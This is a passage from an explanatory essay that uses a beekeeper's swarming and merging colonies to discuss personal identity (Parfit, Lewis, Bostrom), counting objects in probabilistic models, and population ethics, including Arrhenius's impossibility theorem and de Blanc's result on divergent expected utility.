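- how it gets its first attributes, since a colony that she picks for its strength will differ from one that arrives by chance
- what the action takes from existing objects, as a swarm takes bees from colony 2 and a purchase doesn't
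- which background conditions stay the same, such as this year's weather and the quality of the existing queens
- when the new object begins to affect the others, which for a colony could be before or after the main bloom
- when the action is possible, and what happens if she tries it without an empty hive

The description of a removal must likewise identify the object and specify what happens to relations that mention it. If colony 2 dies after swarming, the model has to record whether colony 4 still counts as its daughter. The keeper must also distinguish removing a colony from leaving it out of her records. With crowding from the fourth colony, the original three have scores of 5, 5 and 2. If she stops recording the fourth, the recorded scores total 12. If she sells it and the others recover, the total is 15.

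Removing an object also doesn't always undo its creation. If the fourth colony came from a swarm and she then sells it, colony 2 doesn't get its bees back. The scores are then 6, 4 and 3, which total 13 instead of the original 15.

The description of the action still doesn't determine whether it is a good idea. With crowding, the expected total rises from 15 to 16, but three times the average score falls from 15 to an expected 12, and the total of the original three colonies also falls to 12. The keeper can use the last rule only if she knows which colonies are the original three. This is easy when she buys a colony, but after a swarm she has two groups of bees that both came from colony 2.

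## How to count objects that split, merge or cannot be told apart

When a colony swarms, the old queen usually leaves with some of the bees. The others stay in the hive with the comb and the brood, and raise a new queen. After the swarm in May, one group has colony 2's queen and the other has its hive, so the keeper may wonder which is colony 2.

### Unknown numbers and unsettled numbers

If the keeper doesn't know whether the bees in the old oak are her swarm or a colony from the next valley, she can give each possibility a probability, and she could find out which is right by genetically testing a few bees.

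Now suppose she has followed every bee since May and still asks whether colony 2 is in the hive or in the oak. No test would help, because what she lacks is a rule for applying the word "colony". Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, calls such questions empty, because the possible answers only describe the same outcome in different ways. Giving each answer a probability of 0.5 would be a mistake, since there aren't two possible worlds to divide the probability between.

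Parfit argues that there is not always a fact about whether a later person is the same person as an earlier one. He imagines a series of cases in which a later person has fewer and fewer physical and psychological connections to him, from all of them in the first case to none in the last. If there were always a definite answer to whether that person is Parfit, it would have to switch from yes to no between two neighbouring cases. Parfit finds this incredible unless a person contains some further ingredient, such as a soul.

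A similar series exists for bees. A colony of 20,000 has stayed in its hive if one bee leaves, but has moved if 19,999 leave with the queen. Few people would expect an exact number, such as 11,347, at which staying turns into moving.

Anthony Brueckner objects that this only replaces one sharp line with two, one at each end of the range of unclear cases. Parfit admits that he can't solve this problem, but he doesn't think it shows that every question about identity has an answer.

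### Dividing a person

Surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of some patients' brains. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a simplified version of the tests that followed. A patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked which colour he sees, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other.

Parfit then imagines that he can divide his mind at will. In a physics exam, he divides it for ten minutes, tries a different calculation with each hand, and reunites it to copy out the better one. If dividing a mind ended one person and created two, the exam would involve three people, two of whom lived for only ten minutes. Parfit finds this hard to believe. In his view, a person's existence just consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, so whether such cases involve one person or more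 is not a real question.

His best-known case is permanent. Surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. The argument goes as follows:

1. If surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, the resulting person would have been Parfit.
2. When both transplants succeed, his relation to each resulting person is intrinsically the same as in the single transplant. It therefore contains everything that matters in survival.
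3. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people.
4. So identity is not what matters in survival.

The same reasoning works for colony 2. If the bees in the hive had died just after the swarm left, the keeper would say that colony 2 had moved to the oak. If a storm had killed the swarm, she would say that colony 2 had survived in the hive. When both groups live, each still has everything that would have made it colony 2 if the other had died.

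Parfit thinks the most convenient way to describe his dividing into two people is to say that he would be neither of them, because choosing one would be arbitrary. But he doesn't claim that this description is true, and he thinks it would mislead anyone who still believed that losing one's identity is as bad as death.

The philosopher Peter Unger would reject step 2 because he thinks division brings a regrettable "loss of focus". Mark Johnston accepts step 2 but rejects the conclusion. He thinks the conclusion would follow only if Parfit were definitely neither person, and that the case leaves this unsettled. Parfit finds this distinction implausible. He asks why, if it would matter greatly that he was definitely dead, it wouldn't matter that he was not definitely alive.

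### Two people all along

David Lewis tried to reconcile Parfit's view with the common-sense view that identity matters. He thought of a person as extended in time and made up of short-lived stages, as a road is made up of shorter stretches. In the definition Gilmore quotes in *Homunculi are people too!*, a person is a "maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". R is the relation of mental continuity and connectedness, which includes links of memory, intention and character. "Maximal" means the aggregate isn't part of a larger one whose stages are all R-related to each other.

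Let S be the stage before a division, and S₁ and S₂ the stages of the two people afterwards. S is R-related to both S₁ and S₂, but S₁ and S₂ are not R-related to each other. So there are two maximal aggregates, S with S₁ and S with S₂. Under the definition, each aggregate is a person, so there were two people all along, and they shared their early stages.

This seems to give the wrong number before the division, when we would see only one person. Lewis replies that we don't always count by strict identity. In *Many, but almost one* (1999), he recalls his example of two roads that merge for a short stretch. Someone who crosses there crosses both roads, but we can tell him that he has only one road to cross. Similarly, we can count two people as one before they divide if they have shared all their stages so far.

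In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects that the wrong person survives. Suppose one of Lewis's two people, C₁, dies soon after the division, while C₂ lives for many years. The stage they share is R-related to C₂'s later stages, so if R is what matters, C₁ has what matters despite being dead. Parfit also compares Lewis's account to the claim that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945, since Lewis counts someone who looks exactly like one ordinary person as two only because of what happens later.

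In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis answers that C₁ could not have wanted only his own survival. Before the division, C₁ and C₂ share all their thoughts, so any wish to survive is a wish about both of them. The wish can be weak (let at least one of us survive) or strong (let all of us survive). Lewis argues that the weak wish is the important one, because C₂ clearly gets what matters by living on, even though the strong wish is not fulfilled for C₂ any more than for C₁.

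This reply preserves the link between identity and what matters by replacing the ordinary wish, "let me survive", with a wish about "us". Lewis grants that the new wish is not perfectly commonsensical, and Parfit's objection still applies to anyone who insists on the ordinary one.

*All the World's a Stage* defends another option, on which persons are stages. On this view, there is one person before the division and two after it. Counting persons over a longer period is difficult, because even a single undivided life contains a great many stages.

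### Three descriptions of a swarm

These views suggest three ways to describe what happened to colony 2:

- **Replacement:** colony 2 ended and two new colonies began.
- **Offshoot:** colony 2 continued and one new colony began.
- **Shared past:** two colonies had existed all along and shared everything until May.

The keeper can write each of them in BLOG, using origin functions. Let Swarms(c) be true if colony c swarms, which for simplicity happens at most once. The replacement description needs two new colonies and a function that records the end of the old one:

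```
origin Colony Parent(Colony);
#Colony(Parent = p) ~ TwoIfTrue(Swarms(p));
random Boolean EndsBySwarm(Colony c) = Swarms(c);
```

For the offshoot description, she changes TwoIfTrue to OneIfTrue and deletes the last line. She also has to decide whether the parent colony stays in the hive or leaves with the old queen.

A shared past needs a different structure, because neither colony is the other's parent. The keeper can introduce segments, which are stretches of history between one split and the next:

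```
type Segment;
origin Segment Before(Segment);
#Segment ~ FoundersPrior();
#Segment(Before = s) ~ TwoIfTrue(Splits(s));
origin Colony Last(Segment);
#Colony(Last = s) ~ OneIfFalse(Splits(s));
```

Each segment that doesn't split is the last segment of exactly one colony, which consists of that segment and all the earlier ones that led to it. The valley starts with three segments, and colony 2's split adds two more. Four of the five segments don't split, so there are four colonies, two of which share a segment. The model needs a final year, because a line that split forever would have no last segment.

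Suppose the keeper's value is the total health score minus 4 points for every colony that ends. If she prevents the swarm, the valley is worth 15. If she allows it, the total score is 18, and the bees do the same things whichever of the three descriptions she uses. Under replacement, one colony has ended, so the valley is worth 18 − 4 = 14 and she should have prevented the swarm. Under the other two, no colony has ended, so the valley is worth 18 and she was right to allow it.

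The descriptions also differ on other events. A swarm sometimes returns to its hive, for example because the queen did not follow. When the keeper unites two colonies, she can say that a new colony replaces both, that one absorbs the other, or that both continue and share all their later stages.

| Event | Endings under replacement | Endings under offshoot | Endings under shared past |
|---|---|---|---|
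| Colony 2 swarms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colony 2 swarms, and the swarm returns within the hour | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The keeper unites colonies 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The returning swarm is a case against replacement. The same bees are back in the same hive, but the keeper still has to deduct 12 points for what happened during the hour. The physics exam with three people raises the same problem.

The offshoot description depends on an arbitrary choice. If she values only the original three colonies, their total after the swarm is 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 if colony 2 is the group in the hive, and 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 if it is the group with the old queen. (Under replacement only colonies 1 and 3 are original, for a total of 9. Under a shared past all four colonies are, for a total of 18.)

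If two colonies can share a past, the number of colonies in April depends on whether one swarms in May. The keeper would reduce April's number from four to three by preventing the swarm. A causal model whose equations use only earlier variables can't compute that number until the swarm has or hasn't happened. She can avoid this problem by counting April's colonies as Lewis counts merged roads, which gives three whether or not the colony swarms.

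Lewis's weak and strong wishes also correspond to different penalties. Suppose the swarm dies in its first winter while the bees in hive 2 live on. A keeper who follows the strong wish deducts 4 points, while one who follows the weak wish deducts nothing because a colony with the same past survives.

The weak version avoids the disagreement. She can deduct points only when a line dies out, meaning that no colony descended from a particular founder is left. She then deducts no points for a swarm under any of the descriptions, whether or not it returns. This follows Parfit's approach of asking what made endings seem bad and valuing that directly. But if she thinks losing the swarm is bad even though its line continues, she has to say what was lost, and she may find that it is just the lives of several thousand bees.

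### Too many candidates

Even a colony that never swarms has unclear edges. Suppose ten bees have begun to drift between hive 1 and its neighbours, and may or may not still belong to colony 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to include or exclude them, and each gives a slightly different group of bees that is about as good a candidate for colony 1 as the others. Hive 1 contributes 6,144 points to the keeper's total if every group is a colony with a score of 6, and nothing if no group is a colony.

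Unger introduced this problem of the many in 1980. Lewis illustrates it with a cloud, which has no exact boundary, and with a cat called Tibbles that is shedding 1,000 hairs. The difficulty is that many good candidates for being the cloud or the cat are present at once. Unger says in *The Mental Problems of the Many* that his 1980 argument has little to do with puzzles such as how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap, although the problem resembles them.

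One of Lewis's solutions is that we never decided exactly which group "colony 1" refers to, and rarely need to. Using a method he takes from Bas van Fraassen, he calls a sentence super-true if it is true under every acceptable way of deciding. Each way picks one of the 1,024 groups and rules out the rest, so it is super-true that hive 1 contains one colony. Oddly, it is also super-true that some group is a colony, but not super-true of any particular group that it is a colony. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse, and thinks we can learn to accept it.

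The keeper could apply the method to values by computing the valley's total under every acceptable way of drawing the colonies' boundaries. If a few drifting bees make no difference to the health scores, the total is always 15. But while colonies 1 and 3 are merging, the total is 15 or 12 depending on how she counts them, so it is super-true that the valley is worth at least 12, but not that it is worth 15.

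Lewis's other solution accepts that all the candidates are cats but counts them by near-identity, since any two share almost all their parts. "There is one cat on the mat" then means that some cat on the mat is almost identical to every cat on the mat, which is close enough to the truth for most purposes. By this method, the 1,024 colonies in hive 1 also count as one.

Lewis points out that two things can each be almost identical to a third without being almost identical to each other. This can break the counting rule. Suppose two groups of 1,000 bees are almost identical if they share at least 950. Group A contains bees 1 to 1,000, group B bees 41 to 1,040, and group C bees 81 to 1,080. A and B share 960 bees, as do B and C, but A and C share only 920. Under the rule, there is one colony, because all three groups are almost identical to B. But there are also two, because A and C are not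 almost identical and B is almost identical to both. Lewis hopes that the candidates in ordinary cases are similar enough to avoid this, but he doesn't claim that they always are.

The rule also doesn't help when the candidates differ by a large part. A man's house with its attached garage is not almost identical to the house without it, but he doesn't own two houses. Lewis uses super-truth for such cases and recommends combining the two methods. *Almost One, Overlap and Function* (2015) argues that shared function is a better guide than shared parts. This might suit merging colonies, since two groups of bees could start to work as one before they had fully mixed.

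Counting almost identical structures as one doesn't remove the duplicates from Oesterheld's sum over all physical structures. The ten-cell heater may be almost identical to the heater plus one cell, since they share ten of eleven cells. But it isn't almost identical to the heater plus fifty cells, and there is no obvious number of added cells at which the two stop being almost identical.

### Identical minds

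Two separate brains in exactly the same state have no parts in common, so near-identity gives no reason to count them as one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether the second brain adds a second experience. He calls the view that it does Duplication and the view that it does not Unification. His question is about experiences rather than persons, since one person might have two identical experiences at the same time.

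Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. Suppose somebody plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to object to making it. Bostrom also thinks it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. If so, nobody could cause any pain under Unification.

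He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and a few get 3.1 by mistake. We can trust our reading because correct readings are much more common. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of either reading occurs exactly once, and the correct reading is no longer more common.

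Bostrom found only one author who explicitly defended Unification, Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap their parts one by one until the brains have changed places. Neither person seems to move across the table at any point, so Zuboff concludes that each was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that at every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience, whatever we say about who is where.

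Bostrom answers the objection that the question is only about words by arguing that the question has content because it has implications for ethics and evidence. This answer creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the number of minds as an input to a value function. If ethics partly determines what the number means, one can't always establish the number first and evaluate it afterwards.

Bostrom next asks when one mind becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines splitting every wire and component of such a computer lengthwise. Neither drawing an imaginary line down the middle nor moving already insulated halves apart would create a second mind. So the second mind must appear when someone inserts the insulation, because only then could the halves respond independently to different inputs.

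The insulation can also be incomplete. If it separates only some components, any separated part of the circuit that is large enough to support an experience by itself has a full duplicate. But if the insulation around every component leaks at random, no particular part of the experience is duplicated while the rest is not.

Bostrom describes the same kind of gradual case in a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output with a probability of 0.99, and on a particular run every gate happens to get it right. As the gates become less reliable, such a run gradually becomes less like a real computation and more like a series of coincidences. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the experience vanishes at one exact level of reliability. He suggests that its quantity falls gradually while it feels the same throughout, so that a system might produce 0.85 of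 a mind. Going from 1 unit of a pain to 0.3 would reduce how much of that pain exists, just as going from two people with the pain to one would, though by a different amount.

The lucky runs would be extremely rare. If each operation has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that a thousand are all right is about 1 in 23,000, and a mind would need far more operations than that. The leaky insulation case doesn't depend on luck, because both halves carry the same signals whether or not the insulation leaks.

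Alternatively, it may be indeterminate whether such a system has one mind or two. Bostrom replies that fractions could still usefully make the concept more precise. If one mind in pain contributes a value of −8, then 1.5 minds contribute −12. If the number of minds is indeterminate, the contribution is −8 under one description and −16 under the other, so we can say only that it is at least as bad as −8.

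A welfare total can include fractional minds if each mind has an amount as well as a welfare score. A BLOG world contains a whole number of objects, but the modeller can add a function Amount(m) and multiply each mind's welfare by it. A rule such as "no mind's welfare is below 2" is harder to adapt, because someone has to decide whether 0.3 of a mind in agony breaks it.

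## How value should change when the number of objects changes

Once the keeper knows how to count colonies, she must still decide how their number affects the valley's value. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga call this step from a fixed population to populations of different sizes a fundamental challenge of population ethics.

### Rules that agree until the number changes

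Suppose the keeper maximises the expected total health of her colonies, while her neighbour maximises the expected mean. With three colonies, the total is always three times the mean, so they rank all three-colony valleys, and all lotteries over them, in the same order. We therefore couldn't tell from their choices among these options who follows which rule.

Now suppose the colonies have scores of 6, 6 and 3. The keeper could split colony 2 into two colonies that score 4 each, or combine colonies 2 and 3 into one that scores 7.

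| Rule | 6, 6, 3 | After the split (4, 4, 6, 3) | After the merger (6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 17 | 13 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.25 | 6.5 |
| Sum of (health − c) | 15 − 3c | 17 − 4c | 13 − 2c |

The split is best by total score, and the merger is best by mean score. The last row uses a critical-level rule, which subtracts a fixed number c from each score before adding them. Under this rule, the split is best if c is below 2 and the merger is best if c is above 2. At c = 2, all three valleys are worth 9.

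Choices between lotteries determine a value function only up to its unit and zero point. If the keeper ranks lotteries over valleys with n colonies by their expected total T, her value function for those valleys must have the form

aₙT + bₙ, with aₙ > 0,

and her choices leave aₙ and bₙ open. The total rule sets aₙ = 1 and bₙ = 0, the mean sets aₙ = 1/n and bₙ = 0, and the critical-level rule sets aₙ = 1 and bₙ = −cn.

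She needs less to rank valleys without lotteries. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, define a population's critical level as the welfare at which adding one more individual would make the outcome neither better nor worse, if nobody else is affected. The critical levels and the rankings of populations of the same size together determine the whole ranking. To compare (6, 6, 3) with (4, 4, 6, 3), we add a colony at the critical level to the smaller valley, so that both have four. Under the mean, the critical level is the current mean of 5, so we compare totals of 20 and 17. Under the total rule it is 0, and the totals are 15 and 17.

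Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that data on some scenes never determine what happens in a scene with a new structure. They don't apply their theorem to values, but there is a parallel by analogy. Whatever the keeper has decided about valleys of some sizes, many value functions agree with all of those decisions and disagree about the next size. Ejaz and Bareinboim make prediction possible again by assuming something about how causes combine. In population ethics, axioms about adding individuals similarly limit how value can change with the number of individuals.

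### The total

Population ethicists usually assign zero welfare to a neutral life, which is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below it are not.

Ranking outcomes by total welfare is attractive partly because it lets us ignore everyone whom a choice doesn't affect. In an example from Parfit, a parent has a child with a disability. If the family spends its spare resources on this child, the parent has a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child 5. If the family has a second child and spends the resources on that child instead, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) add Euclid to the example, who died long ago and whose welfare is the same either way.

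The total rule favours the second child by 12 to 11, whatever Euclid's life was like. The average rule favours the second child only if Euclid's welfare was below −8, although nothing the family does can affect Euclid. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so the family should have the second child.

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the standard counterexample to the total rule. The rule ranks ten billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare of 100 each, below two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at a welfare of 1 each. In the keeper's case, 31 colonies with a score of 1 each would be better under the same rule than three with a score of 10 each.

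It is hard to avoid this conclusion while keeping the idea that adding a life worth living is always an improvement. A proof by Blackorby and colleagues shows why. With numbers filled in, it goes like this:

1. Start with 100 people at 10.
2. Add 801 people at 1. By assumption, this is an improvement.
3. The average is now 1,801/901, or just under 2. If equality is never worse than inequality with the same total, giving all 901 people that average is at least as good.
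4. Raising everyone to exactly 2 is better still.

So 901 people at 2 are better than 100 people at 10. The same steps work however high the starting level is and however close to zero the final one is, provided we add enough people.

### The average

The average rule rejects step 2, because people at 1 lower the average, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also doesn't need a neutral level. If the keeper relabelled her scores to run from −5 to 5, the mean would still be higher after the merger than after the split. The total, which was higher after the split, would now be higher after the merger. The sums would be 0 for the original valley, −3 after the split and 3 after the merger.

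The average rule gives its worst results when lives have negative welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) describes a world where one person lives in constant torture. Under the average rule, a world with millions of people whose lives are only slightly less terrible is better. Likewise, in a population with welfare levels of 6 and −14, the average is −4, so adding someone at −2 counts as an improvement.

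The average also depends on which colonies the keeper includes in the population. In her valley alone, the split lowers the mean score from 5 to 4.25. If she includes 1,000 colonies elsewhere with a mean score of 1, the split raises the overall mean from 1,015/1,003 ≈ 1.012 to 1,017/1,004 ≈ 1.013, so it counts as an improvement. If the colonies elsewhere have a mean score of 5, the split lowers the overall mean and counts as a change for the worse.

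The mean outside her valley has in effect become the critical level for decisions about it. More generally, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if the unaffected background population is large enough, the verdicts of the average rule and many other non-additive rules converge with those of some additive rule. Someone who adopts the average rule to avoid adding things up may therefore end up making the same choices as someone who adds, with a critical level that depends on people those choices don't affect.

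### Critical levels

A critical-level rule adds up welfare as the total rule does but requires a new individual to exceed α, the critical level, before its existence counts as an improvement. The case for it rests on a theorem that Blackorby and colleagues report. Suppose a ranking of populations depends only on people's welfare and meets five conditions:

- Relabelling people makes no difference.
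- Raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement.
- Small changes in welfare don't cause jumps in the ranking of populations of the same size.
- The ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on whether people who are equally well off in both exist at all.
- At least one population has a critical level.

Then the ranking must follow the sum

Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)],

where uᵢ is the welfare of individual i and g is a continuous, increasing function. If g flattens out at higher levels, the rule gives priority to the worse off. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as well requires a positive α.

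These conditions settle most of what comparing three-colony valleys left open. Comparisons between valleys with the same number of colonies determine g, apart from its unit, so only α remains. If the keeper accepts the conditions, a single judgement about when a fourth colony would make no difference fixes α, and therefore also determines what a fortieth colony is worth.

The objection to a positive α is that it makes some good lives count as bad. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with a critical level of 30. One person at −30 contributes −30 − 30 = −60, while four people at 10 contribute 4 × (10 − 30) = −80. The rule therefore ranks one life that is not worth living above four that are. Arrhenius (2000) calls this sort of result the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

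Another of his objections involves no bad lives. If the critical level is 5, two people at welfare level 1 are worth −8, and ten people at level 4 are worth −10. The rule therefore ranks the second population lower, even though it is larger, perfectly equal, and better off both in total and on average.

A positive critical level can also appear to favor killing if colonies are scored at a single moment. With α = 5, the keeper's valley is worth 0, but it would be worth 2 if colony 3 died. The mean would rise too, from 5 to 6. Blackorby and colleagues instead give one lifetime score to everyone who ever lives, so a death lowers a score but doesn't remove anyone from the sum. In their example, α is 2 and two people have lifetime welfare of 4 and 1, so the value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Ending the second life early would reduce its welfare to 0 and the value to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. Killing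 the second person therefore makes things worse, even though it would have been better not to create them, since the value with only the first person is 2. To apply this method, the keeper would need a lifetime score for every colony that ever lives in the valley, including the dead ones.

### Those who exist either way

A person-affecting rule is based on the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Blackorby and colleagues favour critical levels, but they accept one of the rule's premises, that nobody gains by coming into existence, because a person who was never created would not exist to miss out. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls comparativism, we therefore compare two outcomes only by how they affect people who exist in both.

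The usual counterexample also comes from Parfit. A woman has an illness that would permanently disable any child she conceived now. If she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one. Most people think she should wait. Comparativism gives her no reason to wait, because neither child exists in both outcomes.

For a value function there is a more basic problem. Suppose Ann exists in any case and has a welfare of 5, and consider three outcomes:

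- A: only Ann exists.
- B: Ben also exists, at 2.
- C: Ben also exists, at 8.

A is as good as B and as good as C by this rule, because Ann is the only person A shares with either. But C is better than B, because Ben exists in both and is better off in C. No function can give A the same number as both B and C while giving C a higher number than B. If we say instead that A can't be compared with the other two, a single number for each outcome still can't represent the ranking, because any two numbers can be compared.

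The keeper's rule of adding up the scores of the original three colonies avoids this by never changing the list. It gives every valley a number, but it would never give her a reason to feed a colony founded later, even one that had been in the valley for years. The rule's result for the split also depends on whether either half is still colony 2. If one is, the original colonies' total falls from 15 to 13. If neither is, comparativism would compare only colonies 1 and 3, whose scores haven't changed.

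### An impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would escape all these counterexamples. Arrhenius proves that no complete and transitive ranking based only on welfare can meet six conditions:

- **Dominance:** if two populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are even worse off.
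- **Minimal non-extreme priority:** for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** some population of equally well-off people with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **No Sadistic Conclusion:** adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
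- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** a perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower, positive average.

Five populations are enough to show how the conditions conflict. Suppose a welfare level of 100 is very high and levels of 1 to 4 are very low. Suppose also that ten people at level 100 are enough for both conditions that require only "some" number or population. If they aren't, the same argument works with larger populations.

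| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 2,020 people at 2 |
| Q | 20 people at 100 and 2,000 at 1 |
| R | 20 people at 100 and one at −1 |
| S | 10 people at 100 and 11 at 4 |
| T | 10 people at 100 and 2,010 at 3 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. P is at least as good as Q, because P is equal and has a higher average (2 instead of 1.98).
2. Q is at least as good as R. Starting from 20 people at 100, Q adds people with positive welfare and R adds someone with negative welfare.
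3. R is at least as good as S, by minimal non-extreme priority. Starting from ten people at 100, R adds ten more and one person at −1, while S adds 11 people at 4.
4. S is at least as good as T. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 at 4, which are at least as good as T because T is unequal and has a lower average. So adding T's 2,010 people to the ten is no improvement. If S were worse than T, adding S's 11 people would be bad, and by the addition condition adding T's larger and worse-off group would be at least as bad. S would then be at least as good as T after all.
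5. T is better than P, because everyone in T has at least 3.

Steps 1 to 4 make P at least as good as T, which contradicts step 5.

Each rule avoids the conclusion by breaking one of the steps. The total breaks step 4, since S adds up to 1,044 and T to 7,030. The average and a critical-level rule with α = 5 both break step 2. Ranking populations by their worst-off member breaks step 3. The philosopher Theodore Sider described, but did not endorse, a rule that breaks step 1. For lives worth living, it gives the highest welfare a weight of 1, the next k, the next k², and so on, with k between 0 and 1, so a small gain for the best off can outweigh a larger loss for others.

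Some philosophers, including Hare, Mackie, Ryberg and Tännsjö, accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so the theorem poses no problem for them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proves another version that replaces the condition of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion with one that still rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that any number of terrible lives, together with enough lives barely worth living, are better than a population of excellent lives. This version also allows some populations to be incomparable. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, concludes from such theorems that choosing a rule appears to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

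Someone unsure which rule is right might weight each rule by how likely it is to be right. Suppose the keeper gives 90% to the mean and 10% to the total, and measures both in points of health. Ten colonies at 9 then beat ten at 4, but they lose to 34 at 4, because adding colonies at 4 raises the total and leaves the mean at 4. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value generally favours the choices of total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely.

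### When the number has no limit

Any rule that adds up value over an unlimited number of objects can also fail under uncertainty. In the earlier case, the number of colonies is 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the expected number is infinite. If each colony adds 1 to the value, the expected value is infinite too.

An infinite expectation makes it impossible to compare options in the usual way. If the keeper doubled every object's value, the expected total would still be infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of facing this distribution would also have an infinite expected value, so it would count as better than any option with a finite one.

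The problem comes from both the distribution and the rule. If the number of objects instead follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the probability of n objects is e^(−λ)λⁿ/n!, and the expected total is λ. The factor n! grows so quickly that even a value of 2ⁿ for a world with n objects has a finite expectation. When λ = 3, that expectation is e³, or about 20.

Capping the number also works. If the number in the first example can't exceed 2²⁰ (about a million), the expected total is 21. Doubling the cap raises it to only 22, so the keeper could get a usable answer without knowing her valley's exact limit.

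### De Blanc's theorem

These examples start with a convenient distribution. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, asks what happens to an agent that takes every computable hypothesis about its environment seriously. His theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.
- There is a computable minimum for these probabilities. Given a program's number i in some list, one can calculate a positive number ρ(i), and if the program describes an environment, the environment's probability is at least ρ(i). For example, ρ(i) could be 2⁻ⁱ.
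- Utility depends on the agent's infinite sequence of percepts and is computably unbounded. A program can find finite beginnings of a sequence that guarantee as much utility as one likes, whatever comes after.

Every policy therefore has an infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also unbounded in the negative direction, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses short programs with enormous outputs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then gives it percepts whose utility is at least the program's output. The minimum probability of these environments shrinks only at a computable rate, so for infinitely many of them, utility times probability is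 at least 1. A series with infinitely many such terms can't have a finite sum.

The constructed environments produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, so they make the calculation fail for every policy. Evidence can't rule them out, because they are consistent with all the evidence so far.

De Blanc calls the restriction to percepts perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. It is like supposing that people care about their perception of their family rather than about their family. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the number of colonies, because that number may differ between worlds that look the same. But a similar argument works if the keeper's probability for each number is at least 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it (in a language where no program is the beginning of another). A short program can print 2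 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, and that number multiplied by its probability is still enormous. Larger numbers with short programs make this product grow without limit, so the expected number of colonies is infinite.

### Bounded values, thinner tails and means

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, since its expected value always exists. There are two ways to bound the keeper's total, and they change different judgements.

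One option is to transform the total T, for example into 1 − e^(−T/100). This doesn't change how she ranks valleys when there is no uncertainty, but it changes her choices between lotteries, even with three colonies. She now prefers a certain total of 15 (worth 0.139) to a coin toss between 0 and 30 (worth 0.130), although the expected totals are equal. At a total of 1,000, she is so close to the upper bound of 1 that she would refuse a gamble that almost certainly doubles the total but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything.

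The other way is to dampen the effect of numbers. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + ... + kⁿ⁻¹,

which can never exceed 1/(1 − k). This preserves every choice between lotteries over three-colony valleys but changes comparisons between sizes. With k = 0.9, the split raises the value of the keeper's valley from 13.55 to 14.62. With k = 0.5, it lowers it from 8.75 to 7.97. Ng's rule also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and one person has a welfare of 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, and adding one at −1 gives about 94.

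Bounding only the positive side creates a further problem. Suppose happy lives can contribute at most 100 in total, while each miserable life subtracts 1, with no limit on the total subtracted. A world with a million happy people and one miserable person could be worth nearly 99. A world 101 times as large, with the same proportions, would be worth less than zero. If we bound the negative side as well, the millionth miserable life barely matters.

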